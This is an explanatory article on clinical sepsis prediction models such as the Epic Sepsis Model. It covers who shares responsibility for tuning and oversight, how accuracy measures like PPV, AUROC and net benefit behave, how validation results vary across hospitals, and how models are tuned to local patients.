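# Clinical prediction models for early diagnosis: how developers, clinicians and hospitals share the work of tuning and oversight

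## Prediction models in early diagnosis and the people responsible for them

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that turns a patient's data into a score for the risk of a condition. Hospitals use these models to identify patients who may have an undiagnosed disease or may soon develop one. The simplest are point scores that a nurse can add up from pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. More complex models include a formula for the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and a deep-learning program that estimates from a normal-looking heart tracing whether the patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). In the United States, 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI inside the electronic health record in 2024, up from 66%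 in 2023, according to ASTP, the federal health department's technology policy office.

The best-documented use of these models is the early detection of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own organs (WHO, *Sepsis*, 2024). Prompt treatment matters because sepsis can progress to shock and death. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

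### From recorded data to treatment

Suppose a 70-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a cough and a slight fever, and the doctors admit him to a ward. Nurses enter his temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure in the electronic record, which already holds his age, earlier diagnoses and medicines. The laboratory adds his blood results. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-record company Epic Systems and run by hundreds of US hospitals, uses data of this kind to compute a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. Its current version combines many small decision trees, each of which sorts patients by a few yes-or-no questions about the data.

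A sepsis score may be of little use in a patient's first hour at the hospital, even though some patients already have sepsis by then. Epic Systems advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores for patients who have no complete blood count yet, because those scores varied too much in the company's own tests (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

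Overnight the man's pulse and breathing rate go up, and his score rises with them until it passes the threshold at which the model raises an alert. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the alert goes to the doctors and nurses already in charge of the patient, along with plots of his recent trends and how soon they should respond.

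Somebody then has to examine him. A fast pulse can come from pain, dehydration or a blood clot, and the score does not show which of these he has. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) describe sepsis as a clinical diagnosis that no single test should rule in or out. They suggest a "sepsis huddle" after a positive screen, a short bedside team meeting to speed up diagnosis and treatment, though the evidence for it is of low certainty.

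What happens next depends on how likely the clinicians think sepsis is:

- If they judge it probable or definite, they should start antimicrobial drugs at once, ideally within an hour.
- If it is only possible and the man is not in shock, they should investigate quickly and start the drugs within three hours of the first suspicion if the concern remains.
- If infection is unlikely and he is not in shock, they should hold off and keep watching him.

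SCCM rates the evidence behind all three recommendations as very low certainty. The time limit for treatment starts with the alert, but its length depends on which risk group the clinician thinks the patient belongs to. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* points out that physicians may disagree about this. Several professional societies have also objected to rigid deadlines when the diagnosis is in doubt.

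### What the accuracy figures mean

In a hypothetical hospital with 10,000 stays, 4% involve sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the hospital's model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 240 | 960 | 1,200 |
| No alert | 160 | 8,640 | 8,800 |
| All stays | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 240 of 400. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, here 8,640 of 9,600. Both figures depend on knowing who has the condition, so they are little help to a clinician who has an alert but no diagnosis. That clinician needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Here it is 240 of 1,200, or 20%, so four in five alerts are false.

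The PPV depends on how common the condition is. Writing prevalence for the share of stays that involve sepsis,

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

If the same model is used at a hospital where 2% of stays involve sepsis, and its sensitivity and specificity hold, it raises 120 true alerts and 980 false ones, and the PPV drops to about 11%. Staff then have to assess nine patients rather than five to find one with sepsis, even though the model hasn't changed. These numbers are realistic, since Wong and colleagues found sepsis in 2.2% to 7.1% of stays at four US health systems, where the Epic model's PPV was between 13% and 26% at a sensitivity of 60%.

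Overall accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, is a poor guide when a condition is rare. The model in the table classifies 8,880 stays correctly, or 89%. A program that never raised an alert would classify 96% correctly but miss every patient with the condition.

All these figures apply to a single threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of the 400 patients but add false alerts. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the model across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. The patients in the table form 400 × 9,600, or 3.84 million, such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the patient with sepsis scores higher in 85% of them. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Van Calster and colleagues insist that no AUROC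 value shows that a model is useful, because the measure leaves out the consequences of missed cases and false alarms.

The AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though no patient would then appear to be in danger. Calibration, which the AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the condition occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives 500 patients a 10% risk of sepsis, about 50 of them will have it. A score out of 100 is not necessarily a percentage risk. Dutta and colleagues, who tested the Epic model at the Boston-based hospital group Mass General Brigham, warn that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Even among patients above the highest thresholds, fewer than half had sepsis, so a doctor who read the score as a percentage would have overestimated the risk.

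The table makes the model look better than it is because it counts each stay only once. A model that runs every 15 minutes scores each patient 96 times a day and can raise repeated alerts. When Wong and colleagues counted individual scores instead of stays, they found 21 to 35 alerts for every one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for some hours after the first, which reduces the alert burden (the number of alerts staff must handle) but does not make the alerts more accurate.

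### Four parties

Four parties share the responsibility for such a model, and each has knowledge that the others lack.

The developer is the company or research group that designs the model, and it knows how the model works, which patients' data went into it and where it failed in testing. The data team, the hospital's own data scientists and informatics staff, knows how the hospital's records are produced, including which field holds the oxygen setting, how late blood results arrive and what the last software update changed. Bedside clinicians know the patient, including how he looks, how he was yesterday and anything nobody has entered in the record. The governance committee, the hospital body that approves, reviews and can switch off a model, knows the capacity of the hospital as a whole, including how many alerts staff already handle and which wards have people free to respond.

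Much of the work is passing on knowledge about the model. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) lists what a developer should prepare before a hospital tries a model on patients, including a description of the patients in the training data, the model's known limitations, a fixed procedure for missing inputs and a way to record inputs, predictions and outcomes for later checks. In interviews the paper draws on, clinicians asked to see which variables had driven a score and how certain the score was.

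*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* calls for hospitals to have a named clinical owner for each model and an oversight body. It leaves the hospital responsible for authorising the model, even if the vendor supplies documents and updates. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, which combines advice from earlier frameworks, proposes that such a body include data scientists, AI developers, clinicians, experts in ethics and law, and patients. Including developers makes the division of responsibility among the four parties slightly less clear. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and CHAI, the Coalition for Health AI, issued guidance in 2025 that covers policies, local validation and monitoring. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the commission has since added a voluntary certification.

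All of this is advice, and none of it is evidence that patients fare better in hospitals that follow it. In the survey behind ASTP's figures, nearly three-quarters of hospitals said several entities were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four or more, according to Healthcare Dive.

### The decisions they share

The four parties share seven decisions: which outcome label to use, which inputs to include, where to set the threshold, who receives the alert, what response the hospital expects, how to monitor the model, and when to switch it off.

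The outcome label is the computable definition of the condition that a model is trained and tested against. For sepsis, it determines which patients count as having the condition. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 stays. The rate of sepsis was 2.9% under the definition most common in research, 2.0% under the one for public-health surveillance, and 1.2% under one derived from the US rules for hospital quality reporting. The label also sets the time at which sepsis begins, which affects how early an alert appears to come. The research definition is also circular, because it requires that somebody took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated counts as not having it. Developers can write such a definition, but only clinicians can judge whether it matches the patients they would want to be alerted about.

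The Boston group divided the work on inputs in a typical way. Epic Systems fixed the model's design and the list of inputs. The hospital's staff matched each input to its local equivalent and trained the model on about 250,000 of the hospital's past stays. The team made small choices at this step, such as entering room air where the record showed no oxygen treatment, which is sensible as long as nurses record oxygen reliably.

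Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should rest on medical grounds, not on a statistical formula that treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Clinicians have to judge how many false alarms they would accept to find one true case. If they would accept nine, the 960 false alerts in the table weigh as much as 107 true ones (960 ÷ 9), which leaves a gain worth 133 true alerts. If they would accept only four, the false alerts cancel all 240 true ones and the model is no better than having none. At 2% prevalence, the gain is just 11 even if they would accept nine. Van Calster and colleagues call this gain, divided by the number of patients, the net benefit. Clinicians disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable. For the ovarian tumour model, doctors from different countries gave acceptable thresholds from a 5% to a 40% risk of cancer. Somebody has to settle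 on a figure for the whole hospital, and the data team cannot derive it from the data.

When a hospital chooses who receives an alert, it should also decide how that person is expected to respond. An alert can go to the ward nurse, the patient's own doctor or a rapid response team, which is on call to assess deteriorating ward patients. The recipient needs time to see the patient and the authority to order tests. Wong and colleagues recommend team huddles or nurse screens to separate true alerts from false ones, so the hospital needs staff for 1,200 assessments rather than 240.

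Monitoring starts before the first alert, because the hospital needs a written record to compare later performance against. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* proposes that the oversight body agree in advance on warning signs, such as worse calibration, more false positives, clinically important missed cases or harm from actions that followed an alert. New devices, a new software version or a different mix of patients should prompt another review. The data team can measure calibration, but the hospital may learn of a harmful response to an alert only if a clinician reports it.

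Someone also needs to be responsible for switching a model off, because a poor one can stay in use if nobody has the job of removing it. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, would give that job to a chief health AI officer, who would vet new models, monitor those in use and phase out the ones that underperform.

### What human review could add

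In human review, a clinician judges a model's output before anyone acts on it. In the 10,000-stay example, the model produces 240 true alerts and 960 false ones. If reviewers dismiss 80% of the false alerts and mistakenly dismiss 10% of the true ones, 216 true alerts and 192 false ones remain. The PPV rises from 20% to 53%, while the combined sensitivity of model and reviewer falls from 60% to 54%. Review spares 768 patients unnecessary treatment but delays treatment for 24 who need it.

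Those percentages are invented, and real ones could be better or worse. Reviewers may dismiss true alerts more often once they have seen hundreds of false ones. They may also follow the score when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. A correct alert adds nothing if doctors are already treating the patient. Reviewing alerts also cannot help the 160 patients with sepsis whom the model did not flag, who depend on clinicians to keep looking without a prompt. Studies therefore need to show when clinicians who review the model's output do better than the output alone, and when they do better than they would have without the model.

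## Validation studies: how accuracy changes from hospital to hospital

A validation study tests a finished model on patients whose records were not used to build it. Researchers collect the model's scores for every hospital stay over some months, use an outcome label to identify the patients who had the condition, and discard any scores that came after the condition began. They then calculate how well the remaining scores separated patients with the condition from those without. The patients come from the hospitals that supplied the training data in an internal validation, and from elsewhere in an external validation.

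A retrospective study uses old records, while a prospective one collects scores as the model produces them. Clinicians who see those scores may order tests or drugs in response and so change the outcome the model is meant to predict. Silent running, in which the model scores current patients but nobody on the wards sees the results, avoids that problem.

Researchers have tested two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model in these ways, and the published AUROCs range from 0.47 to 0.94. Much of that variation comes from factors other than the model itself.

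### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic Systems released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. It was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up a patient's data with a fixed weight for each item, and Epic built it on pooled records from three health organisations. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals installed the model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63.

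At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model flagged 843 of them, for a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. All but 183 of those 843 patients received antibiotics on time anyway, so staff would have had to answer about 38 alerts to reach one patient with sepsis whose treatment was late.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to the outcome label. Epic had counted the patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis and dated onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing habits differ between hospitals, and a model built on that label is trained to predict sepsis that a clinician has already spotted. The two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently,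 and Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong. A later result fits his explanation. Dutta and colleagues cite another validation of version 1 that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, and its AUROC was 0.83.

The label cannot explain all the variation, because accuracy also differed among hospitals that researchers tested in the same way. A study of more than 800,000 stays at nine hospitals found that version 1 of the Epic sepsis model was less accurate where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very sick patients.

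### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2, which Epic released in 2022, replaced the weighted sum with decision trees and let each hospital retrain the model on data from its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Wong and colleagues ran the largest test of version 2, on 227,091 stays, including emergency department visits. The four health systems were the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each had retrained the model locally before switching it on. To compare them, the researchers found the score cutoff at each system that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

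| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Stays with sepsis, before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

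The same score meant different things at different hospitals, so a threshold from another hospital's paper is of little use, even when both hospitals run the same product. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have raised many more alerts than it needed to catch 60% if it had used Michigan's threshold of 14.

A hospital with a higher AUROC can still have less reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUROC and Oregon the second worst, but an alert was more likely to be right in Oregon because sepsis was about three times as common there.

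The 60% also omits patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. The researchers excluded them because of Epic's advice about first-hour scores. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they count as missed, Michigan's threshold caught about 42% of its sepsis cases (60% of the remaining 70%) and Emory's about 54%. The number of excluded patients depends partly on how fast a hospital's laboratory works.

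Wong and colleagues offer several reasons for the differences. The model did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, usually from infections caught outside the hospital. It did worse at the two systems whose data came only from large referral centres, where patients are more complex and sepsis tends to start later.

The mix of stays probably adds to this. In the study by Dutta and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 over all stays, but 68% of those stays were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The model can easily rank someone with a sprained wrist below a patient who develops sepsis, so such visits raise the overall AUROC. The median stay was about five hours at MetroHealth and nearly a day at Michigan, and MetroHealth's AUROC of 0.92 may be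 largely due to visits of this kind. Clinicians on a ward need to know how well the model separates the patients on that ward, which the overall AUROC doesn't measure.

Version 1 ran in the background throughout the study, so both versions scored the same patients. Version 1's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and its PPV was between 7% and 14% at the same sensitivity. Version 2 performed better at every site and threshold. It was retrained locally at all four sites, and nobody tested it there without the retraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the retraining and how much from the new design.

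Clinicians at all four systems could see version 2's alerts. An alert may have led a doctor to take a culture and start antibiotics, which are part of the research definition of sepsis, so some alerts may have been counted as correct partly because of how doctors responded to them. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that the rate of sepsis had not changed since version 2 went live. This is only partly reassuring, because version 1 had already been sending alerts at all four sites before the switch.

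### One set of scores, three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues avoided that difficulty by running their locally retrained version 2 silently at nine hospitals from March to August 2024. They tested the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. The PPVs below come from thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity.

| Definition | Stays with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
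|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, used in research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1, used in hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event, used in public-health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The highest and lowest AUROCs differ by 0.09, almost as much as those of Michigan and MetroHealth, even though the patients and scores here are identical. A developer who wanted an impressive figure could choose SEP-1 and report 0.94. This would also lower the PPV, because fewer than half as many patients count as septic under SEP-1, so more of the same alerts count as false.

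The model was trained on the Sepsis-3 label, but its AUROC was highest on SEP-1. One likely reason is that SEP-1 relies on abnormal vital signs, blood results and signs of organ damage, which are the kind of data the model uses directly. Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event depend more on clinicians' decisions, because both require cultures and antibiotics.

Sepsis-3 may also date the onset later than clinicians would want to act. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes from eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset, so a warning 3.4 hours before onset would come too late for them. Clinicians reading vignettes in a sepsis survey are probably quicker to suspect sepsis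 than doctors on a full ward, so the survey may overstate how early clinicians act in practice. Even so, a positive lead time before a computed onset is weak evidence that an alert tells clinicians something they don't already know.

### Moving a model without retraining it

All the version 2 figures so far come from hospitals that retrained the model. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) gives an idea of what can happen without retraining. The researchers had trained a neural network on US intensive care records to predict sepsis within the next six hours. Its AUROC was 0.84 on US patients kept out of the training, but 0.67 when they applied it unchanged to 40,132 admissions at eight intensive care units of the Charité hospital in Berlin.

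Differences between patients may explain only part of the loss of accuracy in Germany. The Berlin records contained no culture results, so the researchers inferred an infection from at least three days of antibiotics. The definition of infection therefore differed between the hospitals. The network also used indicators of which measurements were missing. These can reveal which patients worried the staff, but they also reflect local habits, since a blood test that one hospital orders only for worrying patients may be routine in another. The study does not separate the effects of these differences.

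Models do not always lose so much accuracy at a new hospital. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the standard version 2, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. Its AUROC was 0.86, well inside the range that Wong and colleagues found for retrained models. The Boston study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers a single health system, but it suggests that retraining may not account for all of version 2's improvement.

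Specificity varied widely by age, which the overall figure did not show. At a threshold of 25, it was 99% in patients under 34 and 68% in those over 69. In the older group, which includes the 70-year-old man with a cough from the earlier example, the model flagged about a third of the patients who did not have sepsis.

*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, at several sites. Wong and colleagues note that the AUROC of Epic's version 2 is generally lower than the figures published for Sepsis Watch. That doesn't show which model is better, because a fair comparison would need both to score the same patients under one definition, as the two Epic versions did.

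### One verdict per stay or one per score

Most of the AUROCs above are stay-level figures, for which researchers use one score per stay, usually the highest before sepsis began or the patient left. In prediction-level scoring, they judge every score separately by whether sepsis followed within a set time, such as 4, 8 or 12 hours.

Suppose a patient develops sepsis ten hours after arrival. The model has scored her 40 times by then, and only the score at two hours crossed the threshold. At the stay level, the model succeeded because it flagged her before onset. At the prediction level with a four-hour limit, that alert is false because no sepsis followed within four hours, and the 16 scores in the last four hours are all misses. A nurse who examined her at two hours and found nothing would probably agree with the prediction-level result.

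Tuttle and colleagues calculated stay-level and prediction-level figures for the same stays. The AUROC was 0.86 at the stay level and 0.62 at the prediction level. The PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%, which raised the number of false alerts for every true one from six to 24. They attribute the gap to how scores are selected for the stay-level figures. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which excluded any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm. Clinicians also can't select scores this way at the bedside, because they don't know which eight hours come before onset.

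Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop. With a 12-hour limit, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.75 at Michigan and from 0.92 to 0.85 at MetroHealth. The Tufts group used a harder test, calculating performance separately for each hour after admission and averaging the results, so the model had to separate patients at the same point in their stays. They also began two hours after admission, and their model had no local retraining. Any of these could explain the difference.

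Scoring a model once per stay does not always raise its AUROC. In Berlin, using the highest score per stay gave about the same AUROC as judging every hour. The Berlin researchers point out that the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, purely by chance. If patients without sepsis stay longer than the others take to develop it, their highest scores therefore tend to be higher, and the model looks worse. In an emergency department, where most people without sepsis leave within hours, the model looks better. When the researchers corrected for this by cutting off each comparison patient's record at a time taken from a patient with sepsis, the stay-level AUROC rose. Readers of a validation study should therefore check how long the comparison patients stayed before trusting a stay-level figure.

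Wong and colleagues found four to eight alerts for every one that preceded sepsis at any time in the stay, and 24 to 69 for every one that preceded sepsis within four hours. The relevant count depends on how a hospital uses the alerts. The lower count might be acceptable for a list of patients to watch, but a hospital that sends a doctor immediately to each alert would have to staff for the higher one.

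In the four-system study, alerts were most frequent just after admission and became less frequent later. When Wong and colleagues simulated silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the total fell substantially. But when Tuttle and colleagues applied an eight-hour silence, their prediction-level AUROC fell again, from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis had silenced the alerts that would have come at the right time. A governance committee that approves a silencing rule to spare the staff may therefore also be blocking some of the most useful alerts.

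### Models that learn what clinicians already suspect

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate test (lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen) and perhaps antibiotics. These orders go into the electronic record, where a model can read them and raise the patient's score. In a validation study, the resulting alert will look like a correct prediction, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input.

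Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much version 1 gained from this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They searched the records of 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as the first sign that a clinician was acting on a suspicion of sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, that order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, discarding more of the later scores each time.

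| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the PPV is about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis. This means that before a clinician had acted, a patient the model flagged was no more likely to have sepsis than any other patient on the ward.

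A check by Kamran and colleagues suggests that version 1 had learned more than doctors' suspicions. They built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Any model will perform worse early in a stay, when there are fewer data of any kind. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, by 0.15 compared with 0.09, which suggests that its dependence on orders added to the drop.

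The difference between the two falls in accuracy would not measure the size of that dependence. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that cutting off the later scores also changes which scores remain and how common the outcome is among them. Clinical suspicion can also influence a model's scores in other ways, for example when a worried nurse takes a patient's pulse more often. The paper cites research on some 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models that used only administrative data and records of staff activity performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

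Version 2's accuracy dropped much less in the four-system study. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off time back to the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The median warning time before that order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. This is the best evidence that version 2 can identify some patients before their doctors act.

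In their study at Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues report no loss of accuracy on the Sepsis-3 definition when they kept only the scores from before a culture or antibiotic order. But they had already dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotics, so this cut-off removed few additional scores. When they instead cut off the scores at the first lactate order, which plays no part in dating onset, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They nevertheless conclude that accuracy was not significantly lower before clinicians recognised sepsis. The fall in AUROC is hard to interpret, though, because a measure of precision rose at the same time, which suggests that the mix of patients had changed, as Yang and colleagues warn. Version 2's inputs still include medicines and procedures, so its scores still depend partly on what clinicians do.

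If a score rises because a doctor ordered a lactate test, and she then takes the high score as a second opinion, she is relying partly on her own earlier suspicion, so her agreement adds little as a check on the model. The data team can test for this before the alerts go live by comparing accuracy before and after the first relevant order, provided that the outcome label doesn't use the same order to date the onset.

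### Accuracy and benefit

Even a model that passed all these tests might not help anyone. For a patient to benefit, the alert has to reach someone who was not already going to act, that person has to respond, and earlier treatment has to make a difference. Validation studies give partial evidence on the first condition and none on the other two. Wong and colleagues state that they did not design their study to measure the effect on deaths. Dutta and colleagues, whose clinicians never saw a score, also distinguish accuracy from clinical benefit. They found a net benefit for version 2 only at low thresholds, where false alarms are given little weight, and net benefit does not measure how many patients recovered.

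Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, argues that regulators and journals treat accuracy as if it were proof of benefit. He also misreports an accuracy figure himself, presenting the AUROC of 0.87 for version 1 of the model as the share of high-risk patients it identified. That share was 79%, and it included patients whom doctors were already treating.

Validation can also undervalue a model. If the model flags a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised, a study that uses the Sepsis-3 label records a false alarm, even though that patient had the most to gain from the alert.

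## Methods for tuning a model to local patients

A hospital can often improve a model that performs badly on its own patients. The table lists the ways to do this, from least to most intrusive.

| Step | What changes | Can the ranking of patients change? |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping local data fields | Which records supply each input | Yes |
| Moving the threshold | The score that raises an alert | No |
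| Recalibrating the intercept | The level of all predicted risks | No |
| Recalibrating intercept and slope | The level and spread of predicted risks | No |
| Local retraining | The model's parameters | Yes |
| Building anew | Inputs, design and parameters | Yes |

Retraining and rebuilding produce a different model, so earlier validation studies no longer fully apply, and a regulator may have to approve the change. Before changing the model, the hospital should measure how it performs on local patients, as *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* advises. The hospital needs this baseline to tell whether the tuning helped.

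### Mapping local data fields

Mapping means matching each of the model's inputs to the field in the hospital's records that holds the same information. Mapping mistakes are hard to repair later because no formula can recover information that never reached the model.

The data team also has to know what the model does when a value is missing. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in VC-MAES, a Korean deep-learning model that predicts deterioration on general wards. The model reuses a patient's last vital signs for up to 24 hours and assumes a normal result for any blood test the patient has not had. Assuming normal results is reasonable where doctors test every patient who worries them, but where the laboratory is slow or closes at night, it would make some very sick patients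 look well.

How often staff record a measurement can also help a model predict outcomes, because nurses tend to check worrying patients more often. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) found that including these recording patterns slightly improved predictions of death in intensive care. Deleting observations to imitate sparser records reduced the improvement. Retraining on equally sparse records restored it, as did recalibration when half the observations remained. A data team should therefore tune a model on records as sparse as those it will receive on the wards.

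The data team knows where the hospital stores a value, the developer knows what the input meant in training, and nurses know what staff actually enter. A data team working alone might choose a correctly named field that nurses fill in only at admission. The model would then treat a two-day-old breathing rate as current. Bakumenko and colleagues recommend testing a model with different patterns of missing data before clinical use, which could expose some of these mistakes.

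### Choosing a threshold by weighing harms

Suppose clinicians judge that missing a case of sepsis does nine times as much harm as evaluating a patient who doesn't have it. For a patient with risk p, the expected harm of doing nothing is 9p, and the expected harm of an evaluation is 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 10%, so clinicians should evaluate anyone with a higher risk. In general, the risk threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + ratio of harms). A ratio of 4 to 1 gives 20%, and 19 to 1 gives 5%.

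The same ratio goes into the formula for net benefit. With t for the risk threshold,

net benefit = (true alerts ÷ patients) − (false alerts ÷ patients) × t ÷ (1 − t).

At a threshold of 10%, the last term is 1/9. In the 10,000-stay example, the model's 240 true and 960 false alerts give a net benefit of 0.024 − 0.096 ÷ 9, or about 0.013. Evaluating all 10,000 patients would find all 400 cases but evaluate 9,600 patients unnecessarily, for a net benefit of 0.04 − 0.96 ÷ 9, or about −0.067. Evaluating nobody has a net benefit of zero, so using the model is the best of the three options.

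The result depends on how harmful clinicians consider a miss relative to a needless evaluation. If they thought a miss was 99 times as harmful, the same alerts would be worth 0.023 and evaluating everyone 0.030, so the hospital would do better to lower the threshold or evaluate every patient.

These alternatives leave out usual care, in which doctors find many cases without an alert. If doctors would have found 160 of the 240 flagged cases anyway, the model adds only 80. When nine false alerts count as much as one true alert, the model's false alerts offset 107 true ones. The model would then do more harm than good, even though its published net benefit was positive.

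A hospital can apply a 10% risk threshold directly only if the model's score is a calibrated probability, and some commercial scores are not. VC-MAES gives scores from 0 to 100, but when Jang and colleagues tested it, the PPV was 13.6% at a threshold of 60 and 1.1% at a threshold of 14. A hospital that set the threshold at 10, thinking it meant a 10% risk, would flag at least a fifth of its ward patients every day, and about 99% of those alerts would be false. The data team has to use past local records to find which score corresponds to a 10% risk. It can't rely on another hospital's answer, because the score that gave 60% sensitivity on Epic's version 2 ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems.

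Clinicians are the right people to judge the ratio of harms, ideally with patients, but they need the data team to tell them how many alerts their choice would produce. A data team that chooses alone is likely to use a statistical default such as Youden's index, which picks the score with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This default sets a ratio that no clinician has agreed to. Where 4% of patients have sepsis, those without it outnumber them by 24 to 1, so giving sensitivity and specificity equal weight amounts to accepting 24 needless evaluations for each case found. Where 2% have it, the figure is 49.

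### Thresholds set by staff workload

A hospital can also tune a model to the number of alerts its staff can answer. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an early sepsis model for emergency departments whose developers wanted to identify 80% of cases with no more than 15 false alerts a day. The model reached 76% sensitivity, with false alerts for 4.7% of patients, or about ten a day.

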